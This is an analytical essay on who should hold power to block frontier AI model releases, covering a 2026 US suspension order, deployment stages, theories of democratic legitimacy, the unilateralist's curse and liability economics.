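# Who should hold authority to block deployment of frontier AI models

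## What it means to block a model release, and who could do it

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

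Until then, companies had mostly decided for themselves when a model was ready and who could use it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence and security think tank, describes the resulting standards as fragmented and ad hoc. Few of those involved now defend that arrangement. Anthropic objected to the June order, but wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. The current disagreement is over who should hold that power and how they should use it.

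### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing computer code or summarising documents, whereas a narrow system might only play chess. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article critical of US policy from the think tank Center for American Progress, calls this definition a relative benchmark. The models that qualify change as the technology does, so anyone with authority over frontier models has to keep updating which models that authority covers.

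Few organisations can build a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence on AI, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Center for American Progress considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders, and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the other developers. A blocking authority would therefore deal with a dozen or so companies.

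Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights, which the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so what a block can achieve depends mostly on who has copies.

### The stages of deployment

Deployment means making a model available for use. The users may be the developer's own staff, selected partners, the public through an online service, or anyone who downloads the weights. A model often reaches the first three groups in that order, and the weights of many models are never released for download.

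Internal use is the first stage of deployment and the one outsiders see least. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system is already doing real work, often with fewer safeguards than the public version. Some companies run "helpful-only" models, which they design to comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to alter experimental code or launch training runs. Internal use produces none of the user reports, press coverage or outside testing that a public product does, so regulators depend on what the company chooses to disclose. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that it is unclear whether companies assess their internal systems the way they assess public ones.

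An authority whose power begins when a product reaches customers could not block a model's internal use. This gap is serious because companies use their strongest models to help build the next ones. The developer can impose a hold, or temporary block, at this stage, and OpenAI has done so. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, its staff saw failures that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The public knows about the episode because OpenAI disclosed it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was presenting internal deployment as a stage with its own safeguards, between sandboxed research and external deployment.

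Release to selected partners has a longer public history. According to RUSI, OpenAI introduced "staged release" in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model, to give people time to study each version before the next came out. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations using it for defensive cybersecurity. A block at this stage can be partial, since the authority can approve or refuse users by name. The US government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations four days before it lifted the wider order. The stage can also be brief. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after judging its first Mythos-class model too disruptive for all but a handful of organisations.

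When a company offers a model as a public service, it keeps the weights and runs the model on servers it owns or rents. Users reach the model through a website, an app or an interface for other software. The company can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or turn the model off, and it can turn it back on if the alarm proves false. But a shutdown disrupts users. Anthropic objected that the government was pulling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and customers in allied countries lost access as abruptly as anyone else. The disruption grows as more people build their work around a model, which is a reason to settle doubts before launch.

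A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer shut the model down. Websites that host models can remove the files, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no way to withdraw every copy once people have downloaded and shared the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes publication as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The developer also can't see how people use the published model. Others can train it further to remove its safeguards, and a repair reaches only those who choose to install it. An authority can therefore block an open-weight release only before publication. The framework concludes that the warning levels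 in pre-release tests should be more conservative for open-weight models than for closed ones.

Running and adapting the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, so at the frontier the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Even if a company complies fully with a block, its model could still be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

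How much a block prevents also depends on what other models and technologies are available. The same survey uses the term "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds to what these already pose. It estimated that the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year. If that is right, blocking a single closed model mostly delays the danger, perhaps by months, and gives defenders time to prepare. But if each release is judged only by its marginal risk, a long series of releases, each slightly riskier than the last, can add up to a large increase in risk that nobody decided to accept.

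### Advising, delaying, attaching conditions, blocking and recalling

"Oversight" of a model release can mean more than one power. An adviser can only state a view, which the developer is free to ignore. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, acts as an adviser when it reports its findings. A body with the power to delay can hold a model back for a limited time, typically until testing is finished.

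Attaching conditions means allowing a model's release on certain terms. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement in June, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security problems, work on standards for later models, and tell the government when it caught people misusing its systems. A condition can also limit who may use a model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the US government asked OpenAI that same month to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners at first.

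Blocking a model release means making a binding decision that the model may not be deployed, or may not be deployed yet. A recall orders the company to withdraw or restrict a model already in use.

A measure's legal form can differ greatly from its effect. The June order was legally an export control aimed at foreign nationals, but in practice it worked as a recall for everyone. Requests are even harder to classify. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress argues that no company could treat such a request as optional two weeks after the order against Anthropic. It calls the result de facto licensing, in which companies wait for government consent although no law requires it. The timing is consistent with that argument but can't show what OpenAI would have done otherwise.

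It also matters what happens when the authority does nothing. Under approval regulation, also called licensing or preclearance, a product stays off the market until the authority clears it. If the authority only has a power to block, the developer can release the product unless the authority intervenes. An overworked office would therefore hold models back under licensing, but let them through if it only had a power to block. When a developer is about to put a model's weights online, letting the release through may be irreversible.

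### Setting the standard, testing, deciding and reviewing

Each of these powers involves four jobs: setting the standard a model must meet, testing the model against it, making the decision, and hearing appeals. A company that follows its own safety framework does the first three itself. Such a framework is a published policy on how the company tests for severe risks and decides whether to deploy. Outsiders who think the company decided wrongly may have no way to appeal.

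One practical reason to divide the work is that testers need the developer's cooperation. RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the European Union's AI Office access because it is a regulator. An independent evaluator with no power to punish companies may be given more access, but it may also soften its findings to keep that access. This risk is one argument for a legal right of access.

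Standards raise the question of who writes them and whether they are public. Anthropic complained in June that governments had no agreed basis for deciding when a "jailbreak", a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, was serious enough to justify action. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The companies know the subject better than most officials, but they would be writing the test for action against their own products.

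The European AI Office draws its powers to demand information and evaluate models from a published law, while a US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up early government access to models above a classified threshold. RUSI sees this difference as a central issue. A developer cannot easily show that it has met a standard it may not see, and a judge reviewing the decision would have little to measure it against. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to be open to judicial review, and possibly to an override by Congress.

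### The candidates

The company that built the model has the most direct control because it holds the weights and can stop the release at any stage before publishing them. It also bears the commercial cost of stopping.

A regulator is a permanent agency with powers defined by statute and, if the legislature funds it properly, its own technical staff. The executive, meaning a president or government ministers, can use existing powers created for other purposes, as the US Commerce Department did with export controls.

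Courts act when somebody brings a case. A judge may order a company to stop a release, or may strike down a block that someone else imposed. Legislatures write the rules and can override or withdraw powers they have given to others, but they seldom rule on a single product.

Voters can decide a question directly in a referendum, or indirectly by electing the people who will decide it. A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Those recommendations are binding only if a law or a prior promise makes them so.

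### Four tests

A party that loses a decision will first contest the decision-maker's legitimacy. A decision-maker is legitimate when the people its decision affects have good reason to accept its right to decide, even if they think the decision is wrong. Those people include the developer, its customers, and the members of the public who would be harmed if a dangerous model got out, many of them in other countries.

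Speed is the time from a warning to a decision that takes effect. It matters for lifting a block as well as imposing one, because a mistaken block also does harm for as long as it lasts. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the June order arrived, and removing the order took another eighteen days. How much speed an authority needs depends on the stage. A public service can be shut down within hours of a decision, but a decision that comes a day after the weights are online is too late.

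Expertise is the ability to judge the evidence about a model. It requires trained people and access, because even a skilled evaluator who sees only the public version knows little about the models staff use internally.

A body resists capture if it can keep its decisions from serving the interests of those it is meant to control or those who appoint it. Both kinds of capture are plausible with AI. RUSI observes that a company can gain commercially from being a trusted partner of the US government, and warns that governments can more easily pressure companies that bargain one at a time. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who holds back one company's model while clearing a rival's in which his family has invested. Guarding against that would call for a decision-maker insulated from politicians, which may be harder to defend as legitimate.

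### The kinds of evidence

No single body of evidence covers all the candidates. Political theory and economic models can show what follows from assumptions about rights or incentives, but not whether those assumptions are true. Governments and others have asked lay panels to assess new technologies since the 1970s, and the record of those panels can show how ordinary people handle technical material and whether officials listened. It reveals less about what citizens would do with a veto, because most of the panels only advised. Polls record what people say they want, often on a subject they have barely considered, and deliberation experiments show how their answers change once they learn more. Drug and aircraft regulators have decades of approvals, refusals and recalls behind them, though an aircraft, unlike a model's weights, can't be copied by downloading it. The record of AI releases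 bears most directly on the question, but it is short and much of it comes from the companies' own accounts. Statutes and proposals set out an authority's powers on paper, but the authority might not dare to use them against a company with hundreds of millions of users.

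## Arguments about who has the right to decide

People sometimes obey a decision they dislike even when they could get away with ignoring it. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) argues that the function of legitimacy is to secure this kind of obedience, and that a government without it must either be ineffective or run a police state. He infers that the need for justification rises with the stakes, so policies that interfere with life, liberty or property need stronger arguments than policies that burden nobody much. Decisions about frontier models can interfere with all three. A block stops a company from using its property and its customers from using a tool they may depend on, while a release that goes wrong could kill people.

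### Input, output and throughput

For Scharpf, a decision has input legitimacy if it responds to what the governed want, usually because they elected the people who made it. It has output legitimacy if it solves problems the governed share. Input legitimacy is hard to achieve because a majority has a claim to bind the minority only if both belong to one political community, and election campaigns don't reliably lead voters or politicians to pursue the common good. Output legitimacy requires protection against abuse of power, through courts, independent agencies and bills of rights, but also a government that can act, and each extra body with a veto makes action harder.

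How this trade-off works for AI depends on whether developers can release models by default. Requiring one more body to agree makes releases rarer if models need approval, but it makes blocks rarer if models can be released unless several bodies agree to block them. In the second case, adding a check on power can mean less caution about models.

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), by the Boston University political scientist Vivien Schmidt, adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between the public's demands and the final policy. It depends on whether the process works, whether officials answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see the process, and whether it is open to people and groups with an interest in the result. Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for low participation, and high participation for poor results. A fair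 procedure can't make up for a lack of either, but an incompetent or biased one discredits both. She illustrates this claim about how the public reacts with European cases but does not test it directly. Her claim fits Anthropic's objection to the June order, which concerned the procedure more than the power to block.

The elements of a good procedure can also conflict. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, warn that including more outside groups may do harm if too many are of one kind, such as businesses. This is a danger in frontier AI, where a dozen companies hold most of the technical knowledge. Openness has a limit too, because a full account of how a model helped testers plan an attack would also help attackers.

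A company deciding whether to deploy its own model has weak input legitimacy. Its customers can leave and its shareholders can vote, but nobody chose either group to represent the people a release might harm. Its claim to authority rests on output legitimacy, because it knows the model best and can act fastest, though its interests can differ from the public's. Its throughput legitimacy depends on its own choices, since it can publish its reasons and invite outside testers, or stop doing so.

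An agency's input legitimacy is indirect. Scharpf points out that independent agencies rest on legislation, which sets their purposes and which an ordinary majority can repeal. Their main claim to legitimacy is output, which depends on the quality of their staff and their access to the models. An agency can do best on throughput, if the law makes it publish standards, hear the developer and defend its decisions in court. An official who uses a power meant for something else, as the Commerce Department did with export controls, gives up much of that advantage.

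A citizens' assembly's right to decide is harder to judge. Its members resemble the public more closely than legislators do, but the public didn't elect them. They rely on others for technical evidence, so the quality of their decisions depends partly on who briefs them. They can deliberate openly and give reasons, but the public can't vote them out after the assembly ends.

### The people a release affects

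Input legitimacy depends on who counts as "the people". Under the all-affected principle, everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. A frontier model can have users in most countries, and the victims of an attack planned with it could live anywhere. But the company and the government able to stop its release may both be in one country.

In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), the political philosopher Robert Goodin explains why electorates follow borders. People who live near one another tend to interact more often, more deeply, over more subjects and with more certainty, so borders were once a fair way to group people who affected each other. Goodin argues that distance is no longer a good guide to who affects whom. He also thinks the old boundaries can't be justified by the narrower all-subjected principle, which gives a vote on a law only to the people bound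 by it, because states now write many laws that reach foreigners abroad. The June order singled out foreign nationals, who had no vote for the government that issued it.

The all-affected principle is difficult to apply to a model release because nobody can list the affected people beforehand. Whom a model harms depends on whether it is released and how people use it. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a person's interests must be actually, probably or only possibly affected for that person to have a say. If possibility is enough, almost everyone in the world has a claim to a say in almost every frontier release. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* finds that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, and that under this reading the principle can't serve its original purpose of defining electorates.

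Some people also have much more at stake than others. Angell and Huseby would weight each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. Goodin argues that, in practice, people asked to state their own stakes have a reason to exaggerate them. Equal votes are defensible in an ordinary legislature because it handles so many subjects that a voter's high stakes in one roughly offset low stakes in another. A single-purpose body, such as a water board, lacks that balance, and so would an international authority over AI releases.

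Goodin's remedy is a higher tier of government with limited powers, with representatives elected by everyone affected across borders. No such tier exists for AI. The European Union offers a more modest model. As Scharpf describes it, national governments, each answerable to its own voters, agreed by treaty that the European Central Bank should keep prices stable and left the bank to work out how. Voters can expect such an agreement to leave them better off than no agreement would, but not to match their wishes. A treaty on AI risk could be legitimate in the same way, though only for people in the countries that signed it.

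A country with a frontier developer decides for people in other countries whether it blocks a model or allows its deployment. Blocking the model denies them a product, while deployment exposes them to a risk that nobody asked them about. The all-affected principle supports giving them a voice in both cases, which is less than a veto.

### Citizens chosen by lot

Elections favour people with money, connections and confidence. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, wants to put ordinary citizens at the centre instead. In *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy*, she warns that public deliberation could lose credibility along with the elected institutions people associate it with. Her book *Open Democracy* proposes an "open mini-public", a large assembly filled by lottery. Joshua Cohen, writing in the symposium that opens with Mansbridge's *Introduction*,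 lists the other parts of her proposal: citizens can bring proposals to the assembly, an online platform collects ideas from everyone else, and all voters decide central issues by referendum.

James Fishkin, a political scientist, developed the Deliberative Poll, which surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they receive balanced briefings and discuss an issue in moderated groups. The later answers are meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information. This would give an authority that can block AI models an informed public view from people with no stake in a particular company, which no ordinary poll can provide. In *Random Assemblies for Lawmaking?* (2018), Fishkin supports an official role for such samples but sees serious problems in a full-time chamber chosen by lot. He prefers short meetings at defined points in the lawmaking process, which would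 suit occasional decisions about standards better than a steady flow of releases.

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to giving citizens' assemblies the power to decide. She notes that their defenders claim both that the members are like the rest of us and that deliberation improves their judgement. If people should obey an assembly because it judges better, a panel of experts might judge better still, and so might an assembly that included foreigners or excluded biased citizens. If they should obey it because its members resemble the public, deliberation can undermine that reason, since it is meant to change the members' minds and they may no longer think like the people outside.

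An outsider also can't assume that they would have reached the majority's conclusion by taking part, since the minority heard the same evidence and disagreed. Lafont thinks a citizen who has to obey the assembly anyway is deferring blindly. That citizen could check the assembly's reasoning by reading its papers, but would then be relying on their own judgement instead of the assembly's. Lafont would rather use assemblies to contest established opinion. If an informed sample sides with a minority view, for instance, campaigners can use the result to reopen the argument.

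Defenders reply that governments must act on some version of public opinion, and that opinion formed after study is a better guide than opinion formed from headlines. They also point out that people already obey many decisions whose reasoning they haven't followed. Daniela Cammack notes in the symposium that ancient Athenians accepted that councillors and judges drawn by lot acted on behalf of the whole city. But she also notes that when everyone who wanted to take part could have done so, it is fair to infer that those who stayed away were content to let others decide, which can't be inferred about people a lottery never gave the chance. Landemore's referendum would give everyone that chance, but few decisions about a single model could wait for one.

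In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont distinguishes political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference. The distinction matters because publishing an assembly's evidence informs outsiders but gives them no power over the result. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, a commentary on her book, finds her arguments against rule by lot good but not strong enough to rule it out.

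Her objection is much weaker if an assembly acts under a law that the legislature can amend, because voters can then undo the assembly's decisions. This protects voters when the assembly blocks a model, since a later majority can lift the block, but not when it lets a company publish a model's weights. Any assembly, agency or company that had final authority over an open-weight release and approved it would commit everyone else permanently.

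### Rule by experts

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument for "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. The argument is that political questions have true answers, that only a small elite knows them, and that the people who know them should rule, so the elite should rule. The first two premises look unusually strong for frontier models, because whether a model can help a novice write working malware is a factual question that few people have the skill and access to answer.

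In *Democratic Authority* (2007), David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, rejects the third step. He grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but calls it a fallacy to conclude that they may give orders: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's knowledge gives a patient a good reason to agree to an operation, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund looks for a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including some that are mistaken.

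Expertise fails that test because reasonable people can doubt who the experts are or suspect them of sharing a bias. In an exchange in Cato Unbound (2006), the libertarian Cato Institute's online forum, Estlund suggests that educated people might have traits that distort their moral judgement and that nobody has yet thought to check for. A possible source of bias is easier to identify in AI, since many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that sell them.

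In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Estlund, however, argues that democratic decisions bind people because they come from a procedure that reasonable people can accept and that does better than chance, not because more people support them. If fairness were all that mattered, Estlund argues, a coin toss would do as well as an election. A jury's verdict similarly binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because trials are reasonably good at separating the guilty from the innocent.

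The philosopher Jason Brennan, quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, concedes that knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, but argues that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling over others. His argument is a good reason to keep an untrained panel from interpreting test results, but not to give the decision to a laboratory's scientists.

Estlund's argument is also compatible with a large role for experts. If a legislature sets up a technical panel, publishes its terms and allows appeals, the panel's authority comes from that arrangement. Its members' knowledge is the legislature's reason to appoint them.

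### The case for company discretion

The company paid for the model and its staff built it. Owners normally decide whether to sell what they have made, to whom and on what terms, without first having to show that the sale will benefit society. Anyone who wants to override that choice must justify doing so, and on Scharpf's account the justification must be strong because the override interferes with property. A majority vote may not be enough. Goodin wants to extend voting across borders but still holds that there is a private sphere majorities may not enter, and notes that some people would have it protect associations as well as individuals.

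Developers' claim to decide for themselves is stronger because releasing a model resembles publishing. A model's weights are a file of numbers, and its output is mostly text, code and images. People who write chemistry textbooks or post code online don't generally ask permission first, although some readers will misuse what they publish. If publishing it breaks the law, the state can act afterwards and has to prove its case. Licensing would instead make developers justify a release beforehand. Aside from any constitutional limit on licensing speech, this would affect users as well as developers, because people use models to learn things and to put their own thoughts into words.

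The danger grows with the number of users. An authority that decides which models may exist influences what hundreds of millions of people can find out. It could block a model that answers awkward questions about the government and cite safety as the reason. It might not have to, since a company awaiting clearance has a strong incentive to remove those answers in advance. When companies decide separately, a user who dislikes one company's restrictions can try another's product, but a single licensing office would leave no such alternative. Estlund's question also applies to this office, since knowing more about AI safety than a company wouldn't by itself entitle its officials to give that company orders.

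The reply to these arguments is that deployment can harm people who had no part in the transaction. Unlike a customer who accepts a model's terms, a hospital patient whose records disappear because a stranger used the model to break into the hospital's network has agreed to nothing. Ownership has never included a right to expose the neighbours to any danger the owner thinks worthwhile. Caplan recommended relying less on democracy and more on private choice and free markets. Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) records Estlund's answer that voters and market actors are the same people, and that many market mistakes, like voting mistakes, affect everyone.

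A defender of the company can fairly answer that it doesn't rule anyone by releasing a model, because it gives no orders, and that almost every useful product puts somebody at risk. The harm argument therefore can't justify requiring approval for every model before release. Lawsuits and penalties after the event may be enough for modest harms, and they restrict speech less than advance approval does. They work badly when victims can't trace the damage to a model, when the damage exceeds what the company could pay, or when nobody can reverse it. A severe attack using an open-weight model could meet all three conditions.

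The argument from expression also weakens as models do more than produce text. A book on network security leads to a break-in only if a reader decides to attempt one and has the skill, whereas a model working as an agent can carry out much of the attack itself. The case for company discretion is therefore strongest for what a model may say, including offensive or politically unwelcome answers, and weakest for severe physical or digital harm to outsiders, which is the starting point of most proposals for blocking deployment.

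### Setting the risk and judging the model

Somebody has to decide how large a chance of disaster to accept in return for better medicine, cheaper software or an advantage over a rival country, and technical skill isn't what qualifies someone to make that choice. The people who would bear the risk have the best claim to a say, which is a reason to give the authority to a legislature, perhaps advised by an assembly and eventually bound by a treaty. Company discretion and free expression limit what that legislature may regulate, but they don't entitle a company to set the level of risk for everyone else.

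Whether a particular model exceeds that level is mostly a question of fact. The right to be heard is little help in deciding who can test a model well, finish within a week and resist pressure from the company or the president. Central banking and jury trials already divide the work this way, with one body setting the goal or the law and another applying it.

The division is less tidy with AI, because tests rarely give a clear answer. Suppose the law forbids releasing a model that gives a novice "significant" help in making a biological weapon. Testers must decide how much help is significant, and what to do if their results are still uncertain by the launch date. Both are choices about how much risk to accept, and the testers will make them on everyone's behalf unless the legislature says who bears the burden of proof.

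## Models of error, incentives and delay

Careful testers can read the same uncertain result and disagree about whether a model is safe to release. The decision then depends on whether release requires approval from one tester, a majority or all of them. Simple probability shows that this rule can matter more than the testers' skill.

### When one yes is enough

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain that when any member of a group can act alone, the group acts too often, even if every member wants what is best for everyone. They illustrate this with Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859, partly for hunting. Many other people could have done so and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The same problem arises with publishing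 a dangerous model's weights. If five developers have similar models, one of them can make the danger public even if the other four hold back.

Let V be the true value of a release to the world, which is negative if the harm outweighs the benefit. Each of n actors estimates V with a random error and releases the model if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so each actor is as likely to underestimate V as to overestimate it.

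If V = −1, releasing the model does net harm, and an actor goes ahead only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five actors refrain is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%, so at least one releases the model 58% of the time. If the five hold a binding majority vote, they release it only 3% of the time, because at least three have to make the same mistake. The actors are equally fallible in both cases, but when each acts alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, which is also why winning bidders at auctions tend to overpay.

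A vote requires the actors to find one another and keep their word. Without a vote, an actor can still require a higher estimate of a model's value before releasing it. If the true values of possible releases are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that four actors do best when each waits for an estimate above 1 instead of above 0. This threshold cuts the chance that any of them releases the V = −1 model from 50% to 9%, while a model with V = +1 is still released 94% of the time. However, each actor has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to follow the same rule.

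Obeying national law may only move the problem from individual actors to countries, because the country with the most favourable estimate will allow the release. A vote among the actors able to go ahead is biased, because people who thought the initiative harmful may never have acquired the means to undertake it. A vote among frontier developers, for example, would leave out anyone who stayed out of the field because they thought it too dangerous.

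*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, objects that history favours people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record may point that way. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues, for example, would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. But Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past institutions may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse helped to offset this. Whether AI developers are too deferential today is a separate question, and their commercial incentives suggest that they are not.

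Those incentives also violate one of the theory's assumptions. Companies profit from releasing models, so their errors probably lean towards optimism, which makes the curse worse. But a company that offers a model as a service can withdraw it, so one mistaken release does less damage than the theory implies. The theory best fits the publication of weights, which cannot be withdrawn.

### When one no is enough

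If V = +1, the release would do net good. Suppose a company, a regulator and a court each hold a veto, and each wrongly objects 16% of the time. All three then approve only about 60% of the time, so they block a beneficial model about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the original problem with the sign reversed. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution that the others support.

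Vetoes do stop harmful models. With V = −1, all three bodies would have to approve by mistake, which happens 0.4% of the time. A majority vote among the three would make each kind of mistake about 7% of the time. V measures only how clearly the evidence points one way, not how bad a mistake would be. To choose between these rules, a legislature must therefore estimate how common harmful models are and how much worse a mistaken release is than a mistaken block. If half of all candidate models are harmful, the three vetoes are better than the majority vote when a mistaken release is more than about five times as bad as a mistaken block. If only one model in a hundred is harmful, a mistaken release has to be more than 500 times as bad. A biological attack might be that much worse than a mistaken block, but a flood of spam would not.

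### When everyone relies on the same tests

In practice, a company, a regulator and an outside evaluator may all read the same test results, some of which the company produced. If the tests miss a dangerous capability, all three miss it. The next table shows how often each rule leads to a mistake as the errors become more correlated. A correlation of 0.5 means half of the variation in the errors comes from a shared source.

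| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can release a harmful model | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| A majority of five can release a harmful model | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| Any one of three can veto a beneficial model | 40% | 32% | 16% |

Shared tests weaken the curse because they make it less likely that one actor is far more optimistic than the rest. But they also remove most of the protection of a vote, since five bodies that make identical errors are no better than one. An additional reviewer therefore helps mainly by bringing different evidence, such as tests the developer has not seen or records of internal use, which exposed the problems in OpenAI's long-task model.

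### When a hold is worth its cost

A hold is worth imposing if the expected harm it avoids (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) is greater than the benefit people lose by waiting. This is a special case of a standard rule in the economics of accidents. Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) uses "care" to mean anything a party does, at a cost, to make an accident less likely. Waiting for tests is one form of care. More care is worthwhile until the next dollar spent on it reduces expected harm by less than a dollar.

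In an invented example, a model has a 1% chance of causing 500 billion dollars of harm, so the expected harm from releasing it immediately is 5 billion dollars. A month of testing before release would prevent the harm in half of such cases, but the delay would cost the public 2 billion dollars in lost benefits. Testing therefore reduces expected harm by 2.5 billion dollars, and delaying release for a month has a net expected benefit of 500 million dollars.

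If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.5%. A second month of equally good tests would again cost 2 billion dollars but avoid only about 1.25 billion dollars of expected harm, so the authority should allow the release even though some danger remains.

The result is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. With a 0.8% chance of harm instead of 1%, the first month of tests only breaks even, and no tester can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. False alarms also reduce the gain from the hold, from 0.5 billion dollars to 0.3 billion if 5% of harmless models fail the tests and each failure adds another two months of delay. Where the figures are this close, the decision will depend on who has the burden of proof.

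The form of release can also change the answer. The example assumes that nobody can limit the harm once the model is released, which is roughly true of published weights. Suppose the company runs the model as a service and could switch it off in time to prevent three-quarters of the harm. The expected harm is then 1.25 billion dollars, and the tests avoid about 0.6 billion of it, so a month's delay is no longer worth 2 billion.

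A block prevents less harm if a rival later releases a similarly dangerous model. Suppose the tests reveal the danger and the authority blocks the model, but six months later a foreign company releases one with the same flaw. If defenders have used those months to fix enough systems to halve the damage, the tests avoided 1.25 billion dollars of expected harm instead of 2.5 billion, and that smaller benefit is less than the cost of the delay. If defenders have done nothing, the block has only postponed the harm.

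When customers can buy a comparable product from a competitor, they lose less during a hold, but the company that waits loses more. The company therefore has a reason to resist holds even when they do the public little harm. An authority with power over both companies would avoid this problem, because neither could release a flawed model while the other waited.

The lost benefit may include lives, because keeping a feared technology off the market can leave people exposed to the older one it would have replaced. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on decades of risk regulation, compares the projected deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, about 4,000, with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010. The hold rule can take this exposure into account, but it adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them.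 A patient who would have benefited from a new medicine and the victim of a cyberattack are different people, so a favourable total doesn't settle whether either has a fair complaint.

### Why a company undercounts the harm

A company loses sales while it delays deployment, but most of the harm the delay might prevent would fall on strangers. Liability law is supposed to correct this by making the company pay for damage it causes. Shavell shows that a company facing only lawsuits takes too little care unless victims always sue and it can pay in full. The socially best level of care x minimises x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm. The company instead minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the probability that victims sue and y is what the company owns.

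If the company in the invented example has 100 billion dollars of assets and victims have a 50% chance of suing successfully, its expected payment is 1% of 50% of 100 billion, or half a billion dollars, against an expected harm of 5 billion. A month of tests would reduce its expected payment by a quarter of a billion. If the delay would cost it 1 billion dollars in profit, the company does better by releasing the model, although the public would do better with the hold.

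*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines parties too poor to pay for the harm they cause. An electricity company with 100 million dollars of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can never lose more than it owns. Insurance is only a partial remedy. Someone who owns 30,000 dollars and might cause 100,000 dollars of harm has little reason to insure fully, since seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. Insurance can even reduce care if the insurer can't observe how careful the policyholder is. An insurer could check whether an AI company had run a particular test, but would find it harder to check whether managers had taken the result seriously.

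A company's incentive to be careful also depends on the legal standard. Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it took less than due care. Shavell finds that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because it can avoid paying by taking enough care. But a court would have to decide what counts as due care in testing a frontier model, and the answer changes as testing methods improve.

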